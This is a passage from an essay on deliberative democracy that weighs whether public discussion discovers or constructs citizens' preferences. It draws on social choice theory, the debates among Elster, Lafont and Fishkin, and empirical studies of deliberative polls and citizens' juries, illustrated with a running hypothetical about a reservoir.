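Manin objects that people's prior preferences are unfinished. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Jon Elster argues that some finished preferences are also a bad basis for a collective decision. He criticizes social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual rankings into a collective one, for taking people's preferences as given and assuming that the political process doesn't change them. Elster thinks this treats citizens like shoppers. We can let a shopper have whatever she likes to the extent that her choice affects only her. A vote for the reservoir affects other people, who may reasonably object to the preference behind it if it is spiteful or if the voter has resigned herself to what she expects to happen. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, so his opinion of them is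 a poor reason to keep them from him.

Elster considers the alternative of changing preferences through public debate, an idea he takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and deliberately simplifies. It depends on two claims. The first is that nobody can argue in a public debate that a plan should go ahead just because it is good for him, so he has to appeal to the common good. The second is the psychological claim that a person who keeps appealing to the common good will eventually come to care about it. According to the theory, rational discussion would produce unanimity if it had enough time. Elster has a lot of sympathy for this view, but he points out that time always runs out, especially when the issue is important. People then have to vote, so changing preferences can only supplement counting them.

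Habermas's later work describes a longer process, in which opinions form in conversation, newspapers and associations, formal institutions turn them into decisions, and people then argue about those decisions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont builds on this account. In a passage that Mansbridge quotes, she says that democratic control should respond to considered opinion as it forms and evolves, rather than to opinion at one moment. This makes prediction difficult in a way that Manin's version doesn't, because there may be no point at which the public's view is finished.

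In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Joshua Cohen (1989) argued that, roughly, an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. Cohen wanted real institutions to mirror this ideal, not a planner to work out the agreement alone. But his standard doesn't by itself rule out the planner, because it requires only that people could agree, not that they have.

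The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a government can't be neutral by simply respecting existing preferences, because its own laws helped to shape them. Whether people want something depends partly on whether the law has already given it to them. If Ana's neighbours have a legal right to the river's flow, the city has to ask what they would accept to give it up. If the city has the right, the neighbours have to decide what they would pay to keep the river. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the same residents could appear to value the river highly or modestly depending on who holds the legal right.

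### Four things a discussion can do

"Forming a will" covers several different changes, and they have different consequences for someone trying to predict the result.

Discussion can change people's opinions by correcting their factual beliefs. Suppose Ana believes on the first morning that the water will reach the school, and a hydrologist shows her that it won't. Her opinion of the reservoir improves, although what she cares about hasn't changed. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, gives the example of someone who may switch from coal to nuclear power after learning how each affects the environment, while her underlying preference for a clean environment stays the same. On the strictest version of rational choice theory, this is the only way discussion can change anyone's mind.

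It can also bring out concerns people already have, as the map did when it reminded Ana of her evening walks. List adds that people don't see everything that follows from their beliefs. A resident who has always said that nobody should lose a home for someone else's convenience might not notice that this conflicts with his support for the bypass, which demolished six houses, until a neighbour points it out. He then has to give up the principle or regret supporting the bypass.

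Third, discussion may change which things people want for their own sake. On the first day Ana thinks of the orchards as scenery. Then a farmer tells her about grafting his grandfather's trees, and she starts to want people to keep farming the orchards, even if she moves away and never sees them again. She may have learned no fact that bears on her old aims. List allows for such changes when a consideration that someone had ignored becomes salient to her as a reason.

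Finally, discussion can create options or shared aims that nobody brought to the meeting. Over lunch on the third weekend, the farmer and a city engineer work out that farmers could leave some fields unwatered in dry summers and sell the water to the city, an option no briefing paper mentions. By evening, a group of residents and city people have agreed to look after the river together. Ana wants that group to succeed, which she couldn't have wanted on the first day because the group didn't exist.

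Only the change in Ana's aims and the creation of the water-sharing plan are construction in a strong sense, meaning that her verdict depends on an aim or option that wasn't there when she started. The corrected waterline and the rediscovered evening walks only connect her verdict to concerns she already had.

The distinctions are less clear than these examples suggest. A sceptic could say that Ana had always valued continuity between generations, and that the orchards were a new instance of it. Ana's own account couldn't settle this, but it would help to know whether people like her came to care about orchards only in the groups where that farmer spoke. Her opinion of the water-sharing plan may follow entirely from aims she has had for years, so a forecaster who had thought of the plan could have predicted that she would like it. But he would have had to come up with the plan first, which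 means predicting what farmers and engineers would say to each other over lunch.

### How discussion can give rankings a common structure

Discussion can make people's disagreement more orderly even when it doesn't end it. Suppose the authority offers the valley's residents three options: a full reservoir, a smaller dam that floods half as much, and no dam. A third rank them in that order. Another third put the smaller dam first, no dam second and the full reservoir last. The remaining third want no dam, but would take the full reservoir over the smaller dam, because they think a small dam would spoil the valley without securing the city's water.

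When the options are compared in pairs, two thirds of residents prefer the full reservoir to the smaller dam, two thirds prefer the smaller dam to no dam, and two thirds prefer no dam to the full reservoir. Whichever option the authority chooses, two thirds of residents would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and some political scientists have concluded from it and related theorems that talk of a "will of the people" is incoherent.

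List describes three steps by which discussion could remove the problem. People first agree on what they are disagreeing about, such as how much of the valley to give up for the city's water. They then agree on how the options line up on that question, from no dam to the smaller dam to the full reservoir. Finally, each person finds her favourite point on the line and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Theorists call such rankings single-peaked. When everyone's rankings fit the same line, the middle voter's favourite beats or ties with every other option.

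The residents who put the smaller dam last break this pattern. Suppose the hydrologists persuade them that it would secure most of the supply, and they move it to second place. The smaller dam now beats both the full reservoir and no dam by two thirds to one third. Nobody has changed their first choice, so a pollster who asked only for first choices would have found the same even three-way split before and after the discussion.

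*Deliberative democracy and social choice* (Miller 1992) argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. William Riker accepted that this would solve the problem of majority cycles if it happened, but expected it only on minor issues. In data from nine deliberative polls that List reviews, rankings did become closer to single-peaked after discussion. The shift was larger on issues such as energy supply than on prominent ones such as the future of the Australian monarchy, which partly supports Riker. List also notes that participants may simply be copying opinion leaders whose rankings already have this structure.

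Deliberation may matter less as a remedy for Condorcet's paradox than the early literature hoped. If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. List notes that in a large electorate, slight departures from complete randomness are often enough to make cycles very unlikely.

The common line matters more to how the public will is formed, because a different discussion might have produced a different line. Suppose the residents had decided that the main issue was who would control the water. They might then have placed "no dam" between a smaller dam run by the valley and a full reservoir run by the city. With first choices still split evenly among the three options, "no dam" would now win. Both discussions could be balanced and civil, and could leave the residents quite confident of the result.

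List describes a theorem that bears on whether the outcome of a discussion can be calculated from the rankings people arrive with. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of starting rankings into the rankings people hold afterwards. The rule must produce coherent rankings, keep a unanimous group unanimous, and not force anyone to ignore her own starting view. People's final ranking of any two options must also depend only on how they all ranked those two at the start. The only rule that meets all these conditions leaves everyone's ranking unchanged.

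The last condition should be dropped, because Ana's preference between the reservoir and the valley depends on what she hears about pipes. Without that condition, a forecaster needs to know about options that seem irrelevant to the comparison he cares about, and he may also need to know what information and reasons people have. List allows that chance may also play a part. If it does, no amount of data about the starting point would be enough to predict the result.

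### Deliberating alone

Manin's argument gives other people a large role, but it isn't obvious that they have to be present. Robert Goodin argued in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000) that much of deliberation happens inside each person's head. Even in a conversation, we have to imagine how a question looks from the other person's position before we can understand her point. We can do the same for people who are absent, and in a country of millions we have to, because nobody could listen to everyone. On this view, Ana could do much of her deliberating alone at her kitchen table, by seriously imagining a dry August in a fourth-floor flat in the city.

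Manin, who founded the view that discussion forms the will, moved in a similar direction and came to hold that individuals form their will themselves. Niesen describes Manin's later model as the Athenian assembly, where orators attacked each other's proposals without expecting to convert one another. The audience listened, made up its own mind and voted. Public debate gave people the materials they needed to convince themselves.

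This weakens the claim that people must talk to each other to have a considered view, but it does little to justify skipping deliberation altogether. Goodin's Ana still has to do the imagining herself, and if she is too busy, nobody has deliberated, either in their own head or with others.

The farmer Ana imagines can also use only the arguments she can think of, and she may give him rather weak ones. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that even free speech and a diverse group aren't enough to ensure that people weigh opposing arguments against each other, and that organisers should arrange for people to present them. If that is true of a hall full of people with different opinions, it is presumably more true of one person thinking alone. Ana might correct some facts on her own, notice her own concerns and even acquire new ends, but she is unlikely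 to invent the water-sharing plan, which needed someone who knew about irrigation and someone who knew about the city's reserves.

### Formed wills and manufactured ones

The economist Joseph Schumpeter also thought that the political process produces the will of the people, but he took this as a reason to expect less of democracy. He thought politicians shape what voters want much as advertisers shape what shoppers want. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, object that if leaders manufacture the public will, the influence runs in the wrong direction, since the public is supposed to direct its leaders. Manin denies that a legitimate will exists before politics, so he can't appeal to one in answering Schumpeter and must instead distinguish good ways of producing a will from bad ones.

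Elster would like to say that people's preferences should be autonomous, but he admits that he can't define autonomy positively, so he lists processes that undermine it, including conformity. If everyone in the hall ends up opposing the reservoir, they may have found the better argument, or each may have moved towards what the others seemed to think. A secret ballot doesn't help, because conformity changes what people really prefer. Deliberative theory treats agreement as the ideal, yet Elster says he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it had been unanimous.

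Elster is also suspicious of how arguing for the common good is supposed to make people care about it. Cognitive dissonance is an obvious explanation, but he calls it a dangerous argument to rely on because preferences acquired that way aren't autonomous. Public-spirited language also doesn't guarantee public-spirited motives, because there are usually several ways to serve the common good and each brings an extra benefit to somebody. For example, an engineer whose firm would build a dam may sincerely believe a hydrological theory that implies a dam is the only solution.

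These objections don't refute Manin, and Elster says he wants to find the points in the theory that need strengthening. He thinks discussion can make people more or less rational, depending on its rules and institutions. But the objections do mean that deliberation can't confer legitimacy just by being the process in which people formed their wills, since propaganda is such a process too. Legitimacy must depend largely on the standards for an admissible process, and some of those standards must come from somewhere other than the will that the process produces.

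### Can a sample speak for people who never deliberated?

Everything so far concerns people who take part. Most people don't, and this is where deliberative democrats disagree most sharply among themselves.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which avoids the need for a whole population to deliberate together. Organisers choose a few hundred citizens at random so that they resemble the population, give them balanced information and a weekend to discuss it, and survey them before and after. Fishkin and Mansbridge write that if the sample is representative and the conditions are good, its final judgments should represent what the whole population would think under similarly good conditions. On this argument, if Ana's region held such a poll and 60% of participants ended up opposed to the reservoir, about 60% of the region would have been opposed if everyone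 had spent the weekend that way.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, accepts that estimate, at least for the sake of argument, but denies that it entitles the sample to decide for everyone else. Suppose the organisers don't select Ana. Supporters of mini-publics say she can trust the result because the participants are people like her. But the 40% who came out in favour of the dam are also people like her, and they read the same papers and heard the same experts as the rest. Lafont observes that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Ana could study the arguments to decide which side she agrees with, but then she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the participants'.

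Lafont's deeper objection is that the better deliberation works, the less the sample resembles the public. Before the weekend, the participants' views match the population's, which is why ordinary polls work. Organisers hold the weekend because they expect those views to change. If they do, the sample disagrees with the people it is supposed to mirror, and Lafont thinks it would usurp the people's voice by claiming to speak for them. For her, the question is whether the actual people should rule or the counterfactual people, meaning the people as they would be if everyone had deliberated.

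Fishkin and Mansbridge argue that people who believe in democracy already accept the decisions of majorities that haven't deliberated, even though every majority decision leaves some people on the losing side, so they should take a majority that has deliberated at least as seriously. Fishkin has since supported this argument with a Japanese poll on pensions, in which support for private accounts fell from 69% to 29%. The government had to do something about pensions, and in his view it could listen either to people who had thought about the question or to people who hadn't. He also argues that the public need not follow the participants blindly, because organisers can publish the reasons that changed their minds.

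This seems to me a good reply to the worry that Ana might have been in the minority, because every voter faces the same risk.

It doesn't answer the objection that most of the public never adopted the view. A defeated voter at least voted, whereas Ana only had a chance of being selected.

Lafont has a practical reason for caring about this. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where light criminal sentences work well, but politicians exploit outrage over one offender's horrific crime to demand harsher sentences. He would give sentencing to a commission that includes a representative group of citizens. Lafont replies that such a commission leaves everyone else as easy to inflame as before. She argues that rejection of the death penalty is safe in much of Europe because most citizens there have settled the question for themselves. Similarly, if three hundred people turn against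 the reservoir but nobody else in the region does, the next drought could easily bring the plan back.

But her remedy is slow, and the authority may have to decide by the autumn. Fishkin agrees that a sample is second best. With Bruce Ackerman, he has proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which everyone could take part in local discussions. Lafont would let minorities use a mini-public's result to challenge the majority and reopen a debate, provided that nobody used the result to end discussion. Boeker is more pessimistic. She argues that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from their government, and that mini-publics can undermine this because they are so useful to the authorities.

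Fishkin and Lafont therefore disagree less about what people would think after deliberating than about what authority those hypothetical views give anyone. The same disagreement applies to a planner who predicts the residents' verdict without any deliberation. If Lafont is right, greater accuracy would solve only part of the planner's problem. A perfect forecast for each resident would tell Ana which side she would have taken, so she would no longer have to wonder whether the majority was like her. But she and her neighbours still wouldn't hold the views predicted for them.

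If Fishkin is right, an accurate forecast deserves some weight, but it doesn't have all the authority of a mini-public. Everyone has an equal chance of being selected for a mini-public if the sample is properly drawn. Its members give reasons they actually found persuasive, and they may propose a plan that was not on the original list. A planner relying on a forecast would have to show that these things were unnecessary or provide them in some other way.

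He might decide on the basis of the forecast and still hold the meetings, so that people could form their views. Elster gives a reason to doubt that this would work. He argues that people get the educational benefits of politics only as by-products of seriously trying to achieve something else. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle because they thought they might win. Residents who knew that the authority had already decided would have much less reason to spend three weekends on the briefing papers.

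## What happens to people's views in actual deliberations

If half the residents of Ana's valley change their minds over three weekends, the authority learns very little about whether they discovered their views or formed them. In either case, some people's answers would change and others' could stay the same.

Comparing separate groups of similar residents is more useful. If deliberation helps residents discover preferences they already have, the groups should reach the same views regardless of who speaks first or which farmer tells his story, whereas they could reach different views if deliberation constructs their preferences.

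### Measuring how much the group matters

Suppose the authority randomly divides 300 residents into 30 groups of ten, and each resident rates the reservoir from 0 to 10 at the start and at the end. In this invented example, the final ratings have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 6.0. Residents' initial ratings account for 4.2 of this, because people who began more favourable mostly finished more favourable. Their groups account for another 1.2, and the remaining 0.6 is noise, such as careless answers. Process dependence between groups is then 1.2/6.0, or 20%.

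The square root of 1.2 is about 1.1, so a resident in a fairly pro-reservoir group would typically finish about 1.1 points higher than she would have in an average group. That could move someone near the middle of the scale from opposing the reservoir to supporting it, but it would make no practical difference to the apricot farmer, who starts at 0.

The authority has to assign people at random, because if neighbours chose their own groups, the differences between groups might only reflect who joined them. Group averages also differ by chance. With ten people in a group and individual noise with a variance of 0.6, the averages would have a variance of 0.06 even if the groups had no influence, and the analyst must subtract this before attributing any differences to the groups' influence.

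Even a careful split misses changes that all residents share. If all 300 residents shifted three points towards opposition, their first-day ratings would still predict their final ratings very well. All 30 groups also read the same papers and hear the same hydrologist. If she is unusually persuasive, she influences every group in the same way, and none of that influence appears in the 20%. To detect her influence, the authority would have to repeat the whole event with similar residents and other speakers, which is expensive.

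The noise is ambiguous too, because it can include both construction and careless answers. If a remark over coffee changes one resident's mind for good, that is construction, but the analyst will count it as noise. To separate the two, we need to know how steady people's answers are when nobody has deliberated.

### What people bring with them

American researchers asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse, a political scientist, analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) and found that many people had switched sides. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 about as well as those from 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers should have changed more over four years than over two.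 Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the question and that the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

If Converse was right, deliberation can't uncover most people's views on such questions, because they have none. But Christopher Achen reanalysed the same surveys in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and attributed the apparent lack of views to the survey questions. In his model, people have steady attitudes but report them with a lot of error, because the wording is vague and none of the answers quite fits what they think.

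The same correlations could fit both Converse's and Achen's accounts. Suppose people's answers correlate at 0.4 between any two of the three surveys. This would happen if 40% of people always repeated themselves and 60% answered at random, or if everyone's attitude stayed fixed but accounted for only 40% of the variance in their answers, with error making up the rest. Achen therefore tested whether the errors came mostly from people with little education or interest in politics, as they should if Converse was right. He found that such characteristics explained little of the error, which favours discovery.

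Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder added to Achen's case in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged many questions about the same broad issue so that errors in single answers would tend to cancel. If answers to any two questions on an issue correlate at 0.3, for example, the average of ten has a reliability of (10 × 0.3)/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81, where 1 would mean no error. In real surveys, they found that people's positions looked steadier as the number of questions grew, and could become nearly as stable as their attachment to a party.

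This is good evidence that people hold lasting attitudes on subjects such as the government's role in the economy, but weaker evidence about their views on a particular decision. Ana may have cared about rivers to the same degree for twenty years and still have no idea whether a city should mend its pipes before flooding a valley for a reservoir. A forecaster could measure her general attitude well with ten questions but would still have to work out how she would apply it to the reservoir, which she has not done herself.

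### A panel that began undecided

These surveys include only the attitudes of people who gave an answer. The largest deliberation in the sources with data on what happened to undecided people took place in South Korea in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had taken office promising to end the country's use of nuclear power, and he suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were already 28.8% complete. After an outcry over the money and jobs at stake, he agreed to let a panel of citizens advise him.

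The committee in charge began with telephone interviews of 20,006 people, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, 5,981 of them were willing to take part, and the committee drew 500 of these at random within categories of sex, age and opinion about the reactors. The panel therefore included people for, against and undecided.

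Over the following month, the panel members received a 70-page book in which each side made its case. Half the copies, chosen at random, opened with the case for stopping, and the rest with the case for resuming. Members could also watch eleven online lectures and send questions to experts. In October, 471 of them met for three days. In each of four sessions, they heard both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and then questioned both sides. Many complained that an hour was too short for groups that size, especially since each group had to spend part of it agreeing on its questions.

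At the end, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. In *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, Jung (2017) quoted the committee's chairman as saying that members had become "increasingly convinced" that work should resume, and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. His account suggests that the panel's discussions changed members' minds.

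The successive surveys give a different impression, because the balance between the two camps moved by only about two percentage points. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which used the poll to test language models, reports the share for resuming among panel members who took a side. It was 57.0% before they received any information, 59.3% after nearly a month of studying the materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberating together.

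More members took a side during the deliberation. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) report in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* that about 130 members were undecided before the three-day session and about 13 after it. If we take those round figures literally, about 341 members had a side before the session, 202 for resuming construction and 139 against. Afterwards about 458 had a side, 271 for and 187 against. Resuming gained 69 supporters and stopping gained 48, so 59% of the net gain went to resuming. The undecided members seem to have divided in almost the same proportions as the members who had already decided.

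This result modestly favours the idea that people discover their views in deliberation rather than form them there. If the undecided members had formed their views from nothing over the three days, there would be no obvious reason for them to divide as the others had. A poll at the start that counted only the members with opinions would have come within three points of the final vote.

But the undecided members might have divided that way because they spent three days among people who were already split about 59 to 41, and each sided with whichever of them seemed most sensible. The averages could also hide many members who switched sides in opposite directions. Jang and colleagues point out that the committee released individual answers only for the first survey, so outsiders can't track how any one member's answers changed. The committee also convened only one panel, so there is no second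 group to compare it with.

The panel also reached conclusions beyond its vote on the reactors. Participedia reports that 53.2% of members wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it. Members gave safety an average importance of 6.7 out of 7, higher than any other consideration. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, infers that many members wanted fewer reactors but thought the country could not yet replace these two. Moon adopted both conclusions, letting the builders finish the two reactors and promising not to start any more. A forecaster who correctly predicted only the vote could still have wrongly concluded that the panel favored nuclear power.

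Other deliberative polls have moved opinion much further. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports that in a later Korean poll on how to elect the National Assembly, support for filling more of its seats by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%. The size of a change doesn't show whether people constructed a new preference or discovered one they already had, either in this poll or in the Shin-Kori one. People who had always thought that a party with a fifth of the votes should get about a fifth of the seats might have supported proportional representation from the start if they had known what it was.

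In Japan, a 2012 deliberative poll had the opposite result, increasing support for abolishing nuclear power (Matsui 2020), but we can't learn much from the contrast. The Japanese participants met a year after the Fukushima disaster and discussed the country's energy mix in 2030, whereas the Koreans had to decide whether to finish two half-built reactors. Two publics with the same values might well answer those questions differently. Isozaki makes a similar point about Taiwan, which moved to phase out nuclear power in the same year as the Korean vote. She thinks people in Taiwan and Korea wanted much the same future but faced different constraints.

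### Does the talking change people's minds?

An event such as the Korean one combines reading, lectures, questions and conversation, any of which might explain the result. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate them in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). They studied a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, where twelve people spent four days considering what to do with the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The jurors visited the road, read background material and questioned witnesses before beginning their formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer surveyed them before the event, just before the formal discussion and at the end. Most of the change in their views had taken place by the second survey.

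This counts against the claim that people form their views mainly by arguing with each other, and it fits Goodin's idea that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads. It doesn't favour the idea that people discover their views over the idea that they construct them, since Ana could form a new view alone on a riverbank as easily as in a meeting. But a view that depends mostly on information should be easier to forecast than one that depends on what eleven strangers happen to say.

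Twelve jurors are very few, and they certainly talked to each other during the first two days. The order of events is a bigger problem, because whatever comes first has the best chance of changing minds. If the jurors had argued for two days and then visited the road, the discussion might have seemed to be what changed their views.

Participants in a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether the towns should share some of their tax revenue. A randomly chosen half discussed the airport first, and the other half started with revenue sharing. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had just discussed an issue with similar people who had read the same briefing but not yet discussed it. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin, Donald Green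 and colleagues report that discussion changed opinions considerably on revenue sharing and only slightly on the airport.

The airport had been in the local news for years, while hardly anyone had thought about revenue sharing. The study therefore suggests that discussion changes views most where opinions are least settled, which supports the idea that people construct their views on unfamiliar questions. It doesn't show that they discovered their views about the airport, since they may have formed those earlier, over years of ordinary argument. On the reservoir, Ana is like the people of New Haven discussing revenue sharing, and the farmer is like them discussing the airport.

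America in One Room, a much larger event than the one in New Haven, was held in Texas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters, selected to represent the country, spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Whereas the New Haven participants had served as each other's comparison group, this event had a separate one of 844 people who stayed at home and answered the same questions at about the same times. Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Democrats and Republicans moved towards each other on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, the share of Republican participants who supported making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

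Because there was a comparison group, such changes are hard to attribute to that month's news or to answering a survey twice. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, a follow-up by Fishkin, Valentin Bolotnyy and colleagues, found that a year later participants still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. At least some of the weekend's effects therefore lasted much longer than the shifts in people's ratings of imaginary job offers, which faded within fifteen minutes.

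This result gives little support to either account. Someone who believes in discovery can say that Republicans had always wanted a humane and workable policy and learned that this one was neither. Someone who believes in construction can say that they acquired a new attitude to immigrants by meeting some and hearing their stories. The result does count against extrapolating people's considered views from their first answers or their party's position. A forecaster who did that would have been wrong about a large share of these participants, though very accurate about the Korean panel.

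The voters who met in Texas all heard the same experts. Nobody can tell from that one weekend whether equally fair briefings with different speakers would have brought Republican support down to 30%, 40% or 55%.

### When reasons come to fit conclusions

Suppose Ana thinks the river matters most in the dispute but ranks the full reservoir first because she has heard that everyone sensible does. Deliberation might change her ranking without changing her concern for the river. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) devised the Deliberative Reason Index, which can detect this kind of change.

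Each participant arranges about 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". For the Bloomfield Track, the topics included whether erosion from the road was harming the coral reef and whether everyone in Queensland was better off for having the road. Each participant then ranks a handful of policies, from closing the road to paving it. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their answers to the statements and the correlation between their policy rankings. The idea is that two people should agree about the policies roughly as much as they agree about the issue. The index is high when the two correlations are close for most pairs.

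In a simplified form, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. The farmer, the city engineer and Ana form three pairs. The farmer and the engineer correlate at 0.1 on the statements and 0.0 on the policies, a gap of 0.1. Ana and the farmer correlate at 0.7 and 0.5, a gap of 0.2. Ana and the engineer correlate at 0.5 and 0.2, a gap of 0.3. The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6. The farmer and the engineer agree about almost nothing, but they are the most consistent pair because they disagree to a similar degree about the issue and the policies. The published index uses the same idea but measures each gap as the distance to a line of perfect consistency.

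Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, among them the Bloomfield Track jury. Before the jurors met, their index was −0.07, about what random answers would give. They already agreed on many of the statements, but their rankings of the policies did not reflect this agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by campaigners on both sides, which had divided people with similar concerns. After four days the index was 0.49.

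That is the best evidence for discovery in any of these studies, because it suggests that the jurors had their concerns before they deliberated and then changed their rankings to match. It resembles the moment when the map reminded Ana of her evening walks. But this interpretation depends on what the jurors thought at the start. A rise in the index isn't enough to support it, because the index would also rise if people kept their favourite policies and adjusted their opinions about erosion and tourism to match, as the students with the job offers did with their opinions of private offices.

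The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Two comparison groups, who filled in the surveys without deliberating, give some reason to think the forums caused the rise. In the group from Uppsala, Sweden, the index fell from 0.40 to 0.28. In an Australian study of genome editing, it barely changed in the comparison group, from 0.43 to 0.45, but rose from 0.34 to 0.47 in the jury. Across all the forums, taking part raised a person's individual score by about 0.11 on average.

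The forums differed widely in how much they achieved, and Niemeyer and colleagues found that preparation explained more of the variation than age, sex, education or the length of the event. Groups did better when they first spent time working out how they wanted to treat each other. In Uppsala, one group was briefed on the norms of good discussion, and its score for how well people's conclusions fit their reasons rose from 0.34 to 0.53. Another group worked out its own norms and had some mindfulness training, and its score rose from 0.43 to 0.67. Both procedures look admissible, so the fit seems to depend somewhat on which one the organiser prefers, although with about two dozen people in each group the difference in gains could be luck.

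Some of the improvement may also come from people leaving. In a forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics walked out once they realised their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning scored better without them. The main analysis also covered only 387 people, about half of those who took part in the forums, because the rest did not complete the surveys.

The index has a more basic limitation as a test of whether deliberation discovers preferences or constructs them. Two juries could each score 0.6 when one wants to pave the road and the other wants to close it. The scores would mean that each jury's conclusions fitted its understanding of the issue, but a juror might still have reached a different conclusion on the other jury.

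### Do separate groups end up apart?

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities in 2005. Boulder is mostly liberal and Colorado Springs mostly conservative. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Views within the groups also became more similar, even when members stated them anonymously afterwards.

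People who lean the same way tend to lean further after talking to each other, which psychologists call group polarization. One explanation is that members of such a group mostly think of arguments for the side they already favour, so each member hears several new reasons for that side and few against it. People also grow more confident when others agree with them, and some want to be at least as committed as the rest of the group.

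The increased agreement within groups affects the variance test by raising the share of variance that groups account for. Suppose that before a discussion the variance within groups is 4 and the variance between them is 1, so that groups account for a fifth of the total. If discussion cuts the variance within groups to 1 without moving any group's average, groups account for half, and knowing which group a person was in becomes much more useful for predicting their views.

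The Colorado study favours the view that deliberation constructs preferences, but it has a major limitation. Its groups started with different views, so it can't show that similar people reached different verdicts. It does make it plausible that a moderate from Boulder would have ended up further to the right if she had spent the day in Colorado Springs. In any case, most standards for an admissible process would exclude groups whose members already agree, since they will hear little from the other side.

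Facilitation and discussion rules may keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. In a Finnish experiment, Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund gave some like-minded groups a facilitator and rules for discussion, while others talked freely. They report in *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019) that opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the groups with rules. This gives some support to both accounts, because the rules removed one source of divergence, but the result also confirms that the manner of discussion affects where people end up.

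Deliberative polls come closer to the test, because organisers normally assign participants at random to small, moderated groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 2,601 cases from 21 of these polls, each case being one group's discussion of one issue. They checked whether a group's members became more alike, whether the group moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moved towards the opinions of its more privileged members. None of these changes happened regularly or strongly. Members became very slightly more alike, and groups were slightly more likely to move towards the middle than away from it.

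Farrar, Green and colleagues randomly assigned people to discussion groups in three experiments, reported in *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?* (2009). The initial opinions of a person's group had at most a weak effect on that person's views afterwards.

These results favour discovery over the version of construction in which a few strong personalities determine what everyone else concludes. If Ana takes part in a well-run deliberative poll, it probably won't matter much which table she sits at. But all the tables share a briefing document and a panel of experts, which Goodin and Niemeyer found to matter most. Comparing tables doesn't measure the effect of this shared information, which may be larger than the small effect the studies found.

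For *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), Michael Macy, Sebastian Deri and colleagues asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for their opinions on issues not yet associated with either party. Some people answered independently. The others were divided among several separate "worlds", where each person could see which party's supporters had so far been more inclined to agree with a statement. Every world began with similar people and the same statements, but the debate could develop differently in each.

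Large differences between the parties appeared in these worlds, but a position that Democrats favoured in one world could be favoured by Republicans in another. The first few people to answer, whose opinions differed by chance, linked a statement to one party, and later participants followed that association. Someone who had observed only one world would have seen two parties with opposed convictions, and could easily have invented a theory about why liberals and conservatives were bound to hold those views.

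No other experiment discussed here gives clearer evidence for construction than Macy's, but it tested social influence, not deliberation. Participants heard no arguments, received no briefing and had no reason to think for long about any statement. They also had few prior opinions on the issues. A weekend of balanced discussion might stop such a cascade, since a participant who asked why her party held a view would soon find that nobody knew. The discussion might instead give each side good reasons for a position it had adopted by accident.

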